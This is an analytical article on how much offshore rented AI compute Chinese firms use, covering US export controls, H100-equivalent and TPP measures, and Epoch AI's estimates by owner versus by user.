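# How much offshore rented compute Chinese AI firms use, and whose compute it is

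## What offshore rented compute is and how it is measured

Offshore rented compute is computing power that a Chinese company rents on AI chips located outside mainland China and owned by a non-Chinese company. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train AI models and run them for users, and the US firm Nvidia designs most of the chips discussed here. The Chinese customer never takes possession of the chips. Its engineers log in over a network to load their programs and data, so the arrangement is also commonly called remote access. The data centres are most often in Malaysia or one of its neighbours, and sometimes in Japan, Norway or elsewhere.

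Nobody has a reliable figure for how much offshore compute Chinese AI firms rent. Published estimates range from the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit, to several million. The companies that run the chips know who pays them but do not publish this information, and no public body has collected the figures. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip China can use, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. The Biden administration proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024, but it had not taken effect by the time ChinaTalk wrote. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for much of the business, and the applications may eventually give officials a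 better count than outsiders have. For now, analysts work from press reports and tender documents, and guess at what they have missed.

### The parties to a rental deal

A deal starts with land and a grid connection. A developer builds the facility, including its cooling and backup power. An operator buys the chips, installs them in servers and keeps them running, and a tenant pays to use them. One company can fill several of these roles. The operator may be a hyperscaler (a very large general cloud company such as Oracle or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips).

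Ownership of the chips is often more complicated than the word "operator" suggests. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power, notes that developers or outside investors may own part of a cluster through a joint venture, and that chips can serve as collateral for debt. A company that rents computing power may also rent it out again. Microsoft, for instance, gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. The chips' owner may then know only the cloud company it deals with, not the final user.

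Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), so their deals are closer to long leases than to hourly cloud services. The deals vary widely in size. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, while Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. The company that signs may be a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, rather than the Chinese parent. This is why a press report may describe the customer as Singaporean, and why US rules are based on the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

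An operator can know who a tenant is without knowing what the tenant is doing. Tan writes that cloud companies have the technical means to monitor customers' workloads but generally say they do not.

### Renting, leasing, owning and smuggling

News reports about "Chinese data centres abroad" conflate several arrangements that differ in who owns the chips and in how US law treated them before November 2026.

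| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Where they stand | US licence needed for advanced chips, late 2023 to November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips from a foreign operator | Non-Chinese operator | Outside China | Not on account of the Chinese tenant |
| Leasing a building, or space in one, for one's own servers | Chinese company | Outside China | Yes |
| Owning servers and premises abroad | Chinese company | Outside China | Yes |
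| Smuggling | Buyer in China | Inside China | Yes, and the smugglers evade it |

Leasing space for servers is called co-location. The landlord supplies room, power and cooling, and the customer brings the machines. Offshore rented compute excludes servers that a Chinese company owns and keeps in a co-location hall abroad, but includes servers that a neocloud installs there on the company's behalf. The two kinds of hall look much alike from outside.

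Even careful sources do not always separate rented compute from compute that Chinese firms own abroad. ChinaTalk based its estimate of remote access partly on what it calls dedicated clusters that Chinese entities have built abroad. The estimate's biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ByteDance is renting if Oracle owns the chips, but if ByteDance owned them, they would belong in a different row of the table and the purchase would have needed a licence.

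Smuggling also complicates measurement, because some host countries may be transit points as well. In its November 2026 rule, the US government named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand among places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips shipped to Malaysia may now be serving a Chinese tenant there, serving someone else, or sitting in a server room in China, and trade statistics alone cannot show which. An analyst who adds an estimate of smuggled chips to an estimate of rented ones therefore risks counting the same chips twice.

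### Why Chinese companies rent

Chinese AI firms rent compute offshore mainly because US export controls stop them from buying the most advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, which cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100. It restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were basically the same chips with slower connections, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in about a year, according to the Epoch AI figures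 that ChinaTalk uses.

BIS closed that route in October 2023 with a second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection-speed test, so that arithmetic performance alone could make a chip subject to export controls. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200, a chip from the same period. Chinese buyers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Their combined arithmetic performance equals that of only about 224,000 H100s.

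The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), from November 17, 2023 an exporter needed a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm could no longer buy H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary unless the exporter had a licence.

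That test applies to the buyer of the chip. A Malaysian or American operator that buys chips for its own data centre is not a Chinese company, and its tenant receives the results of calculations, never the hardware. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were also not on the 2023 list of destinations for which every buyer needed a licence, which partly explains why so much of the business settled there. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law firm's guide, the stated aim of the headquarters test is to stop anyone from setting up servers in other countries on which Chinese companies could go on training AI models. Renting still lets them do this. BIS was aware of the problem, but its only action on cloud rental in 2023 was to ask for public comments on the risks, according to a summary on Mondaq (2023).

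In January 2025 BIS moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that scheme, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, and added that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules did not have to stop using their chips.

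That same month, Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal", even when the data centre is in the United States. That was the common reading, but it is now open to some dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS now makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

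A tenant may have a mixture of old and new chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of its computing power. Analysts instead convert the chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Bits are binary digits. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process.) A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 equal 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk uses the same method.

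US export rules use another measure, total processing performance or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations, so in practice one takes the speed on the data sheet and multiplies it by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the controls, and some less powerful chips do as well if they pack enough performance into a small area.

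Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Both measures exclude sparsity, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion operations per second. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

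The choice of measure therefore makes little difference for most chips, but Nvidia's newer chip, the B300, is an exception. According to Nvidia, it performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 10,000 trillion for the first Blackwell chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* includes a specification table that lists the same 8-bit speed, 5,000 trillion operations a second, for both generations. An 8-bit comparison therefore misses the improvement, while TPP captures it by using the highest product of speed and bit length, which for the B300 is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

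The chip also has more than one published speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight of the chips, implies only 4,500 per chip at 8 bits and 13,500 at 4 bits without sparsity.

| Measure | H100 | B300 | One B300 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions, without sparsity) | 1,979 | 4,500 to 5,000 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 3.4 to 3.8 |

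BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so 3.8 H100s per B300 is the better figure for legal purposes. A cluster of 10,000 B300s is then about 23,000 to 25,000 H100e by the usual 8-bit method and about 38,000 by TPP. Some estimates use the B300 as the unit instead, in which case 100,000 H100s come to roughly 40,000 B300-equivalents at 8 bits, or 26,000 by TPP. A 50% gap between two totals may therefore come only from the conversions used. The 8-bit ratio is the right one for comparison with Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures.

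Both measures leave out memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users' questions. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably the better chip for that work.

### Planned, contracted, delivered and running

Early announcements also inflate the numbers. Companies announce data centres years before the machines are on, usually in dollars or megawatts. Megawatts can at least be roughly converted into chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility needs about twice the power of its chips, so a 100-megawatt site has room for about 70,000 H100s. It may hold fewer, because the building may be half empty or full of ordinary servers.

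A contract is firmer evidence than an announcement, but a tenant can sign for capacity that does not exist yet. Tan writes that much of the region's computing power "will serve" Chinese customers who have reserved it, but the passage is about a market whose size is projected for 2030. Adding those reservations to what Chinese companies use today would be a mistake.

The number of chips delivered is also an imprecise guide to the number running. Epoch AI's ownership figures rest mainly on chip makers' revenue, which the makers book when they hand the hardware to their immediate customer. That customer is sometimes a firm that assembles servers, so the machines still have to reach the data centre, and installation can take weeks or months more. Some chips will later fail, which ChinaTalk's total does not allow for. The number of chips running at a given date is of most interest, but there is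 the least direct evidence for it.

### Three ways to assign a chip to a country

Even an exact count of running chips would leave open whose they are. A user count assigns each chip to the country of the company that runs work on it. ChinaTalk uses this method for its China total. An owner count assigns each chip to the country of the company that owns it. Epoch AI counts this way, so it assigns rented chips to the cloud company and leaves them out of its figure for China. A location count assigns each chip to the country where it stands. For example, an H100 in Johor that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents is Chinese by user, American by owner and Malaysian by location.

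## The case for counting rented machines as China's

The argument for the user count starts from the fact that an AI company gets the same result from training a model whether it owns or rents the chips. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on 10,000 rented H100s in Johor gets the same weights it would have got from 10,000 H100s of its own in Shanghai. The operator keeps the rent and the aging chips, and the company can keep using the model after the lease ends.

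Tan accepts that rented compute is more than enough to train frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) and suffices for intelligence analysis and most commercial work. The exceptions are uses such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, for which the user needs physical possession of the chips. Those exceptions matter to a defence ministry but hardly constrain an internet company like Alibaba or ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

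ChinaTalk counts rented chips as part of China's supply, which it defines as the chips inside China (legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones) plus the chips abroad that China can use remotely. It includes the remote chips because the count was meant to find out how well export controls work and how far ahead the United States is. The controls exist to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. If those companies can rent chips they may not buy, a total without rentals makes the controls look more effective than they are. Leaving out remote access would remove more than a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate, and the clusters in Southeast Asia contain newer and faster chips than the ones China could import legally.

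ChinaTalk also published a companion estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the computing power that China's models need for training and for serving users. This method can only count computing power by who uses it, because a model needs the same number of operations whoever owns the hardware. A chip count must therefore include rented chips to be comparable. The two estimates were almost equal, but ChinaTalk's error bars are so wide that the agreement may be partly luck.

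The words "can reach" are too broad, however, because until November 2026 a Chinese company with enough money could in principle have rented almost any chip in a commercial cloud. ChinaTalk notes that American customers can presumably also rent the remotely accessible part of China's supply. If each country's total includes every chip its companies could rent, some chips are counted twice and the shares add up to more than 100%. ChinaTalk's actual estimate is narrower than its definition, because it adds up ranges for particular clusters and groups of data centres and then allows for undiscovered ones. A stricter user count, which would include a chip only while a Chinese company has it under contract, is easier to defend.

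### The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading American AI companies rent their chips too. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five US developers had for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e, median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
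| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | The developer itself |

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added others. If compute were counted strictly by owner, OpenAI would have close to none, although it probably used more than any other developer in the table. xAI would rank far above OpenAI because, as Epoch AI notes, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its chips. Nobody describes the industry that way, because people who ask how much compute OpenAI has want to know how much it can use.

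An analyst who credits OpenAI with 1.7 million H100e that belong to other companies, but credits ByteDance only with what it owns, is using two different methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Like Epoch AI's other ownership figures, this one counts chips by owner and leaves out rented chips. A reader can easily mix the two methods by comparing the 5% with an estimate of what OpenAI uses.

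Chinese customers' contracts also look similar in length to OpenAI's. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long terms, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calls five years typical for such deals. Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

The comparison with American labs is limited, though, because reassigning a chip from Microsoft to OpenAI leaves the American total unchanged, while reassigning one from an American operator to ByteDance moves it to China's total. The American labs' practice shows that a company can work at the frontier without owning its chips, but not which country a chip should count toward when its operator and renter are from different countries. Counting it toward the renter's country depends on the further claim that the renter's nationality is the one that matters. The reason to accept that claim is that the renter decides what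 to run and keeps the resulting model.

### How Epoch AI assigns a rented chip

Epoch AI's user data are the most developed attempt to count chips this way. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the developer that uses it and subtracts it from the capacity available to the owner's own lab (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). For example, Anthropic rents some of Google's chips, so those chips count towards Anthropic's total and not Google DeepMind's.

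The calculation for DeepMind starts with Google's ownership of about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of this was installed and running at the end of 2025, which leaves 3.42 million. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46,

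and 46% of 3.42 million is roughly the 1.58 million in the table. The remainder runs Google's other products or goes to outside customers. The two percentages for DeepMind are soft numbers, as Epoch AI readily admits, and they are a large part of why the interval is so wide.

OpenAI has no fleet of its own, so Epoch AI estimates its compute from its power use and cloud spending as a tenant. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides the power added each year among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to that year's sales, and gets 1.74 million H100e. As a check, it converts OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, into chips at the rental prices of the time and gets 1.64 million. Neither method requires a list of data centres or their owners, and the same methods would work for a Chinese tenant that disclosed its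 power use or its cloud bill.

"Use" here means having the chips available. A developer that rents 10,000 chips and leaves 2,000 idle still counts as using 10,000. This suits the argument for the user count, which is about what a company is able to do, but the totals don't measure how busy the machines are.

Epoch AI has not yet applied the method to any Chinese company. At launch in September 2026, its data covered only the largest US developers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Leading Chinese labs belong in the data in principle, because they compete globally with fewer resources. Epoch AI attributes their absence mostly to its greater familiarity with the American industry. The data therefore support the user count as a method but include no figure for ByteDance or Alibaba.

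### The US government's test

Since November 2026, US export controls have also depended on who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. A subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, as it does under the 2023 rule on chip sales. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such a tenant after the chips have arrived. Two neighbouring halls in Johor with the same owner and identical chips can therefore differ in legal status because of who rents them.

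The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies when an intermediary rents the chips and passes them on. Officials have to trace the contracts down to the company that uses the chips, then trace that company's ownership up to its parent. An analyst who wants to count users by country has to do the same.

BIS calls the measure "a logical extension of existing controls". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to treat remote access more like physical shipments. Tan had made much the same point in May, writing that it is inconsistent to restrict chip sales while leaving the chips' computing power open to remote customers.

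For rentals, though, this changes BIS's earlier position. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A legal test gives only limited support for a method of counting, since governments choose tests partly because they can enforce them. This rule also contains other tests. It adds a licence requirement for five destinations, including Malaysia, and exempts companies with American parents from it. Still, the rule shows that US officials do not think foreign ownership of the chips is enough to keep Chinese companies from using the computing power.

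### Objections to the user count

Critics of the user count can point out that a rented chip may serve an American customer next year. Until May 2026 Epoch AI credited all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, to SpaceXAI. Anthropic then agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 chips, and Epoch moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's, though the chips had the same owner and stayed in the same building. American developers also want more capacity. Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale in August 2026, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports negotiations over another of the same size.

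A count of who uses which machines on a given date can still be valid despite this objection, as long as it states the date. Long leases also weaken the objection. Epoch AI assumes in one calculation that companies write off AI chips over six years, so a lease of five to seven years can cover most of a chip's useful life. A Chinese tenant that leaves early also keeps any models it has trained. But the objection does rule out projecting today's user count several years ahead, particularly now that existing rentals above the rule's threshold need a US licence to continue.

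Another objection is that a company's compute is not at its government's disposal. This applies to some extent to every national total that counts private companies' holdings, including the American one. The objection is stronger for offshore machines, because Chinese officials could in principle commandeer machines in Shanghai but not in Malaysia. They could still pressure the tenant, whose managers are in China, and a government agency can use a finished model without access to the chips. BIS bases its case on that possibility, arguing that large amounts of computing power can produce models useful for military and intelligence work.

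There is little evidence that the Chinese state benefits from the rentals. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. This suggests that parts of the state are interested, but it does not show that all eleven succeeded or that the government has any say over what ByteDance runs. "China's compute" is therefore best read as shorthand for the compute that Chinese companies use.

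Some offshore capacity may also add little to China's AI development because it serves people elsewhere. This objection is strongest for recommender systems, which pick the next video or advertisement and can take up much of a social media company's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of Meta's running AI compute went to its frontier lab at the end of 2025, and it excludes recommender systems from the lab's total. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems from the new licence requirement, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. A count of Chinese AI development by user should exclude them too where possible. ChinaTalk's total does not, so dividing it by Epoch AI's figures for the American labs would overstate China's relative position.

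The objection is weaker for chatbots and other AI products. OpenAI has around a billion users worldwide and used roughly half its compute to serve them in 2025. Epoch AI counts all of that compute as OpenAI's, wherever the users live. It would be odd to apply a stricter standard to a Chinese lab. Serving foreign users also earns the lab money, and without chips abroad it would have to serve them from its scarcer supply at home or give them up.

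Clusters with many tenants are harder to count, because the analyst has to divide the chips among the tenants. Epoch AI faces a similar problem even with American labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own customers, and it is debatable whether the compute used for this should count as Anthropic's. Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to leave out the compute for Microsoft's equivalent service for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Choices like this can change a developer's total by around 10% to 25%, which is tolerable given the other uncertainties.

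Operators should be able to divide a shared cluster's compute among customers by contract. The new US rule depends on this, since its threshold applies to the compute supplied to Chinese-parent customers at one data centre or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating those customers' compute from everyone else's. Outsiders have a much harder time. They can assign a whole campus to one tenant when good reporting shows that the owner built it for that tenant, as Epoch AI does with Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic. Small rentals scattered across shared clusters leave far less evidence, and Tan notes that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a large job over several data centres. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part of the subject. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing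 neoclouds for access, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed.

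## The case for counting machines by who owns them

One reason to count chips by owner is that the evidence is better. Chip makers report their sales to investors, and most of the biggest buyers publish their capital spending, so outsiders can estimate who bought what without seeing rental contracts. Another reason is that owning a machine gives a company more than renting it does.

### How Epoch AI divides up the chips

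Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the sales of the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Ownership is easy to assign for Google and Amazon, because through 2025 they kept the AI chips they designed and rented out time on them. Epoch AI therefore credits each company with all of its own chips.

Most of the work goes into dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from a few very large cloud companies, but it does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI therefore uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, which put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was 0.19 ÷ 0.88, or between 21% and 22%.

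Epoch AI then checks the shares against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget, at a time when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI considered that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. There is also a small correction for price, because the largest buyers reportedly pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds do. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them

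(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6% more chips.

Nvidia does not publish a list of its Chinese customers, so Epoch AI infers their purchases from Nvidia's reported China revenue and from sales of the models Nvidia made for that market, the A800, H800 and H20. It adds 10% to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the 2022 controls. Its median estimate for all these chips is 400,000 H100e. AMD disclosed $390 million of sales of its own China model in 2025, which at $12,000 each comes to 32,500 chips.

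Epoch AI also assigns every Huawei AI chip to China. Buyers in most other countries can get better American chips, and the US government has warned that using Huawei chips could bring penalties. Epoch AI groups all Chinese purchases together, without separate figures for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

### The 5% figure

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling, while the five biggest US hyperscalers owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. This implies a world stock of about 20 million and a Chinese stock of a little over 1 million. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned about 850,000.

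Some of the assumptions could make the Chinese figure too high. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power when measured by the chips' rated speed, which may not match their performance in use. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made.

No later ownership figures have replaced these. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two revisions, both from April 2026, and neither extends the data past the end of 2025. The first removed about 1 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other", which raised China's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. The second added smuggled chips as a separate category, which website users have to switch on.

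The 5% figure is becoming outdated. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects its hardware research. On that trend, more than half of the AI computing power in existence in December 2026 was sold after the period the 5% covers.

The official Chinese share has probably kept falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States had agreed to allow H200 sales to China, but none of the chips had arrived by April, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony by Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank.

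### What an owner has that a tenant lacks

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, excluded remotely rented compute from his forecast of how much AI computing power China would acquire in 2026. He left it out because the Chinese company never owns anything. He did include smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made illegally outside China through proxies. So his test is whether a Chinese company ends up with the chip, regardless of whether the transaction is legal or where the chip was made.

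Ownership matters in practice because when a contract ends, the owner still has the hardware and can use it for the next model, rent it to someone else or sell it. The renter has to find new capacity at the market price at the time. The hardware may not be worth much after a long lease, but a lot can happen before the lease ends.

The owner can also refuse to renew a rental, and a government with authority over the owner can force it to refuse, as the United States now can by denying a licence. US officials have no comparable power over an H20 in a Shanghai server room. In a crisis with the United States, China could count on a million owned chips far more than on a million rented ones, and counting by owner separates the two.

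Counting by owner also includes each chip only once. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm's publishing arm, likewise does not credit tenants with chips it has already credited to operators. A strict user count can avoid double counting too, so the owner count's main advantage here is that it can be checked against total chip sales. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle could be detected because the chips credited to all the owners added up to more than the chip makers had sold. An analyst adding up Chinese rentals has no such total, so a missing deal or one counted twice can go unnoticed.

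### How much Chinese companies can use beyond the 5%

The 5% figure is much too low as a measure of the compute Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 2.8 million H100e, more than twice the amount in Epoch AI's official category. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggests that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by over 60%. Feith objects to looking only at where the hardware ends up because "the compute and most of the strategic benefit flows to China" anyway.

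Rentals explain only part of the gap. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips, which an owner count should in principle include, because a Chinese company that buys a smuggled H100 owns it. Epoch AI left them out at first because they do not appear in Nvidia's reported China sales. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated them at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

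That estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. It discounts that total because some allegations may prove false, then scales it up on the guess that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

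Including the smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's stock from a little over 5% to between 8% and 9%, or 7% to 14% across the interval. These figures still count only owned chips and exclude rented ones.

### Why people read ownership as capability

Epoch AI says its data track who owns compute, not who uses it, and its launch announcement notes that they omit offshore rentals. People who quote "China has 5% of the world's compute" usually leave out this caveat. The omission matters more in AI than it would for most equipment, because even leading AI developers rent most of their machines, whereas a company that uses many lorries probably owns or controls many.

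Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the goal as showing which companies "control" the world's AI compute, but "control" is ambiguous. Oracle controls its chips in the sense that it can decide whom to serve when a contract ends. During the contract, though, the tenant decides what to train on them, and many readers will take "control" to mean that.

Chip production figures can mislead in the same way. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000. He uses this to argue that America has far more computing power for AI. But some of those American chips will go to data centres that serve Chinese tenants, a practice he criticises later in his testimony. The production gap is good evidence that China depends on foreign chips, but weaker evidence of how much computing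 power Chinese labs can use this year.

### Shell companies and Chinese subsidiaries

An owner count can also miss chips that Chinese companies own abroad. Epoch AI identifies China's Nvidia chips mostly by model and by Nvidia's reported China revenue. It would probably miss a Blackwell chip that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought in Malaysia, since the chip is not a model made for China and Nvidia may not report the sale as China revenue. The chip would most likely be counted in the roughly one quarter of Nvidia's computing power that Epoch AI does not attribute to any owner on its list.

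There may be many of these chips. Feith says Chinese subsidiaries abroad were apparently able to buy servers full of Blackwells in the year before May 2026, when BIS confirmed that such sales needed a licence. Freifeld reports in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks Chinese companies were buying "very likely at scale". Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips.

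Nobody has backed these statements with a public count, so they are a poor basis for an estimate. But even 100,000 Blackwells would raise China's official holdings by about 250,000 H100e, or nearly a quarter. BIS let data centres keep using chips they already had, so any that Chinese subsidiaries bought may well still be running. A strict count by owner would include those chips in China's total.

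Shell companies create a different problem, because the buyer on the invoice may never have meant to keep the chips. In the largest US smuggling case, prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro arranged $2.5 billion of sales to a company that had no capacity to store or use so many machines. Most of the machines allegedly went on to China through brokers. A count based on the first sale would assign these chips to the wrong country. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate corrects for some of this, and includes chips that may be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

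Joint ventures are harder still to classify, because there may be no single right answer. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, describes a large Malaysian data centre with Blackwell servers that the local company YTL developed with GDS, a Chinese firm. Its customers include Sea Ltd, a Singaporean company with some Chinese shareholders. An analyst could assign the chips to the partner with the larger stake, divide them in proportion or put them in a mixed category. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and has credited all of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre to xAI for simplicity, although outside investors own part of it. That simplification is reasonable when everyone agrees who runs the site, but it is little help with a venture between a Malaysian and a Chinese company.

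Anyone counting machines by owner could settle some cases with the ultimate-parent test from the US chip rules. Under that test, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia would count as Chinese, but a Singaporean company with a large Chinese minority shareholder or a founder with close ties to China might not.

The US government has also tried a percentage threshold. Its Affiliates Rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm in which they held at least 50%. According to Feith, the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Such a threshold is clear in principle, but an analyst would still need to find out who holds the shares.

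### Listing rentals beside the stock

Supporters of counting by owner can accept most of this criticism and still leave rented chips out of China's stock. They propose reporting rentals on a separate line.

| Category | Estimate for end of 2025 (H100e) | Chinese by owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Huawei chips | A little over 1 million | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Yes, though Epoch AI shows them separately |
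| Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad | No reliable figure | Yes, though Epoch AI probably misses many |
| Rentals from foreign operators | Not in Epoch AI's ownership data | No |

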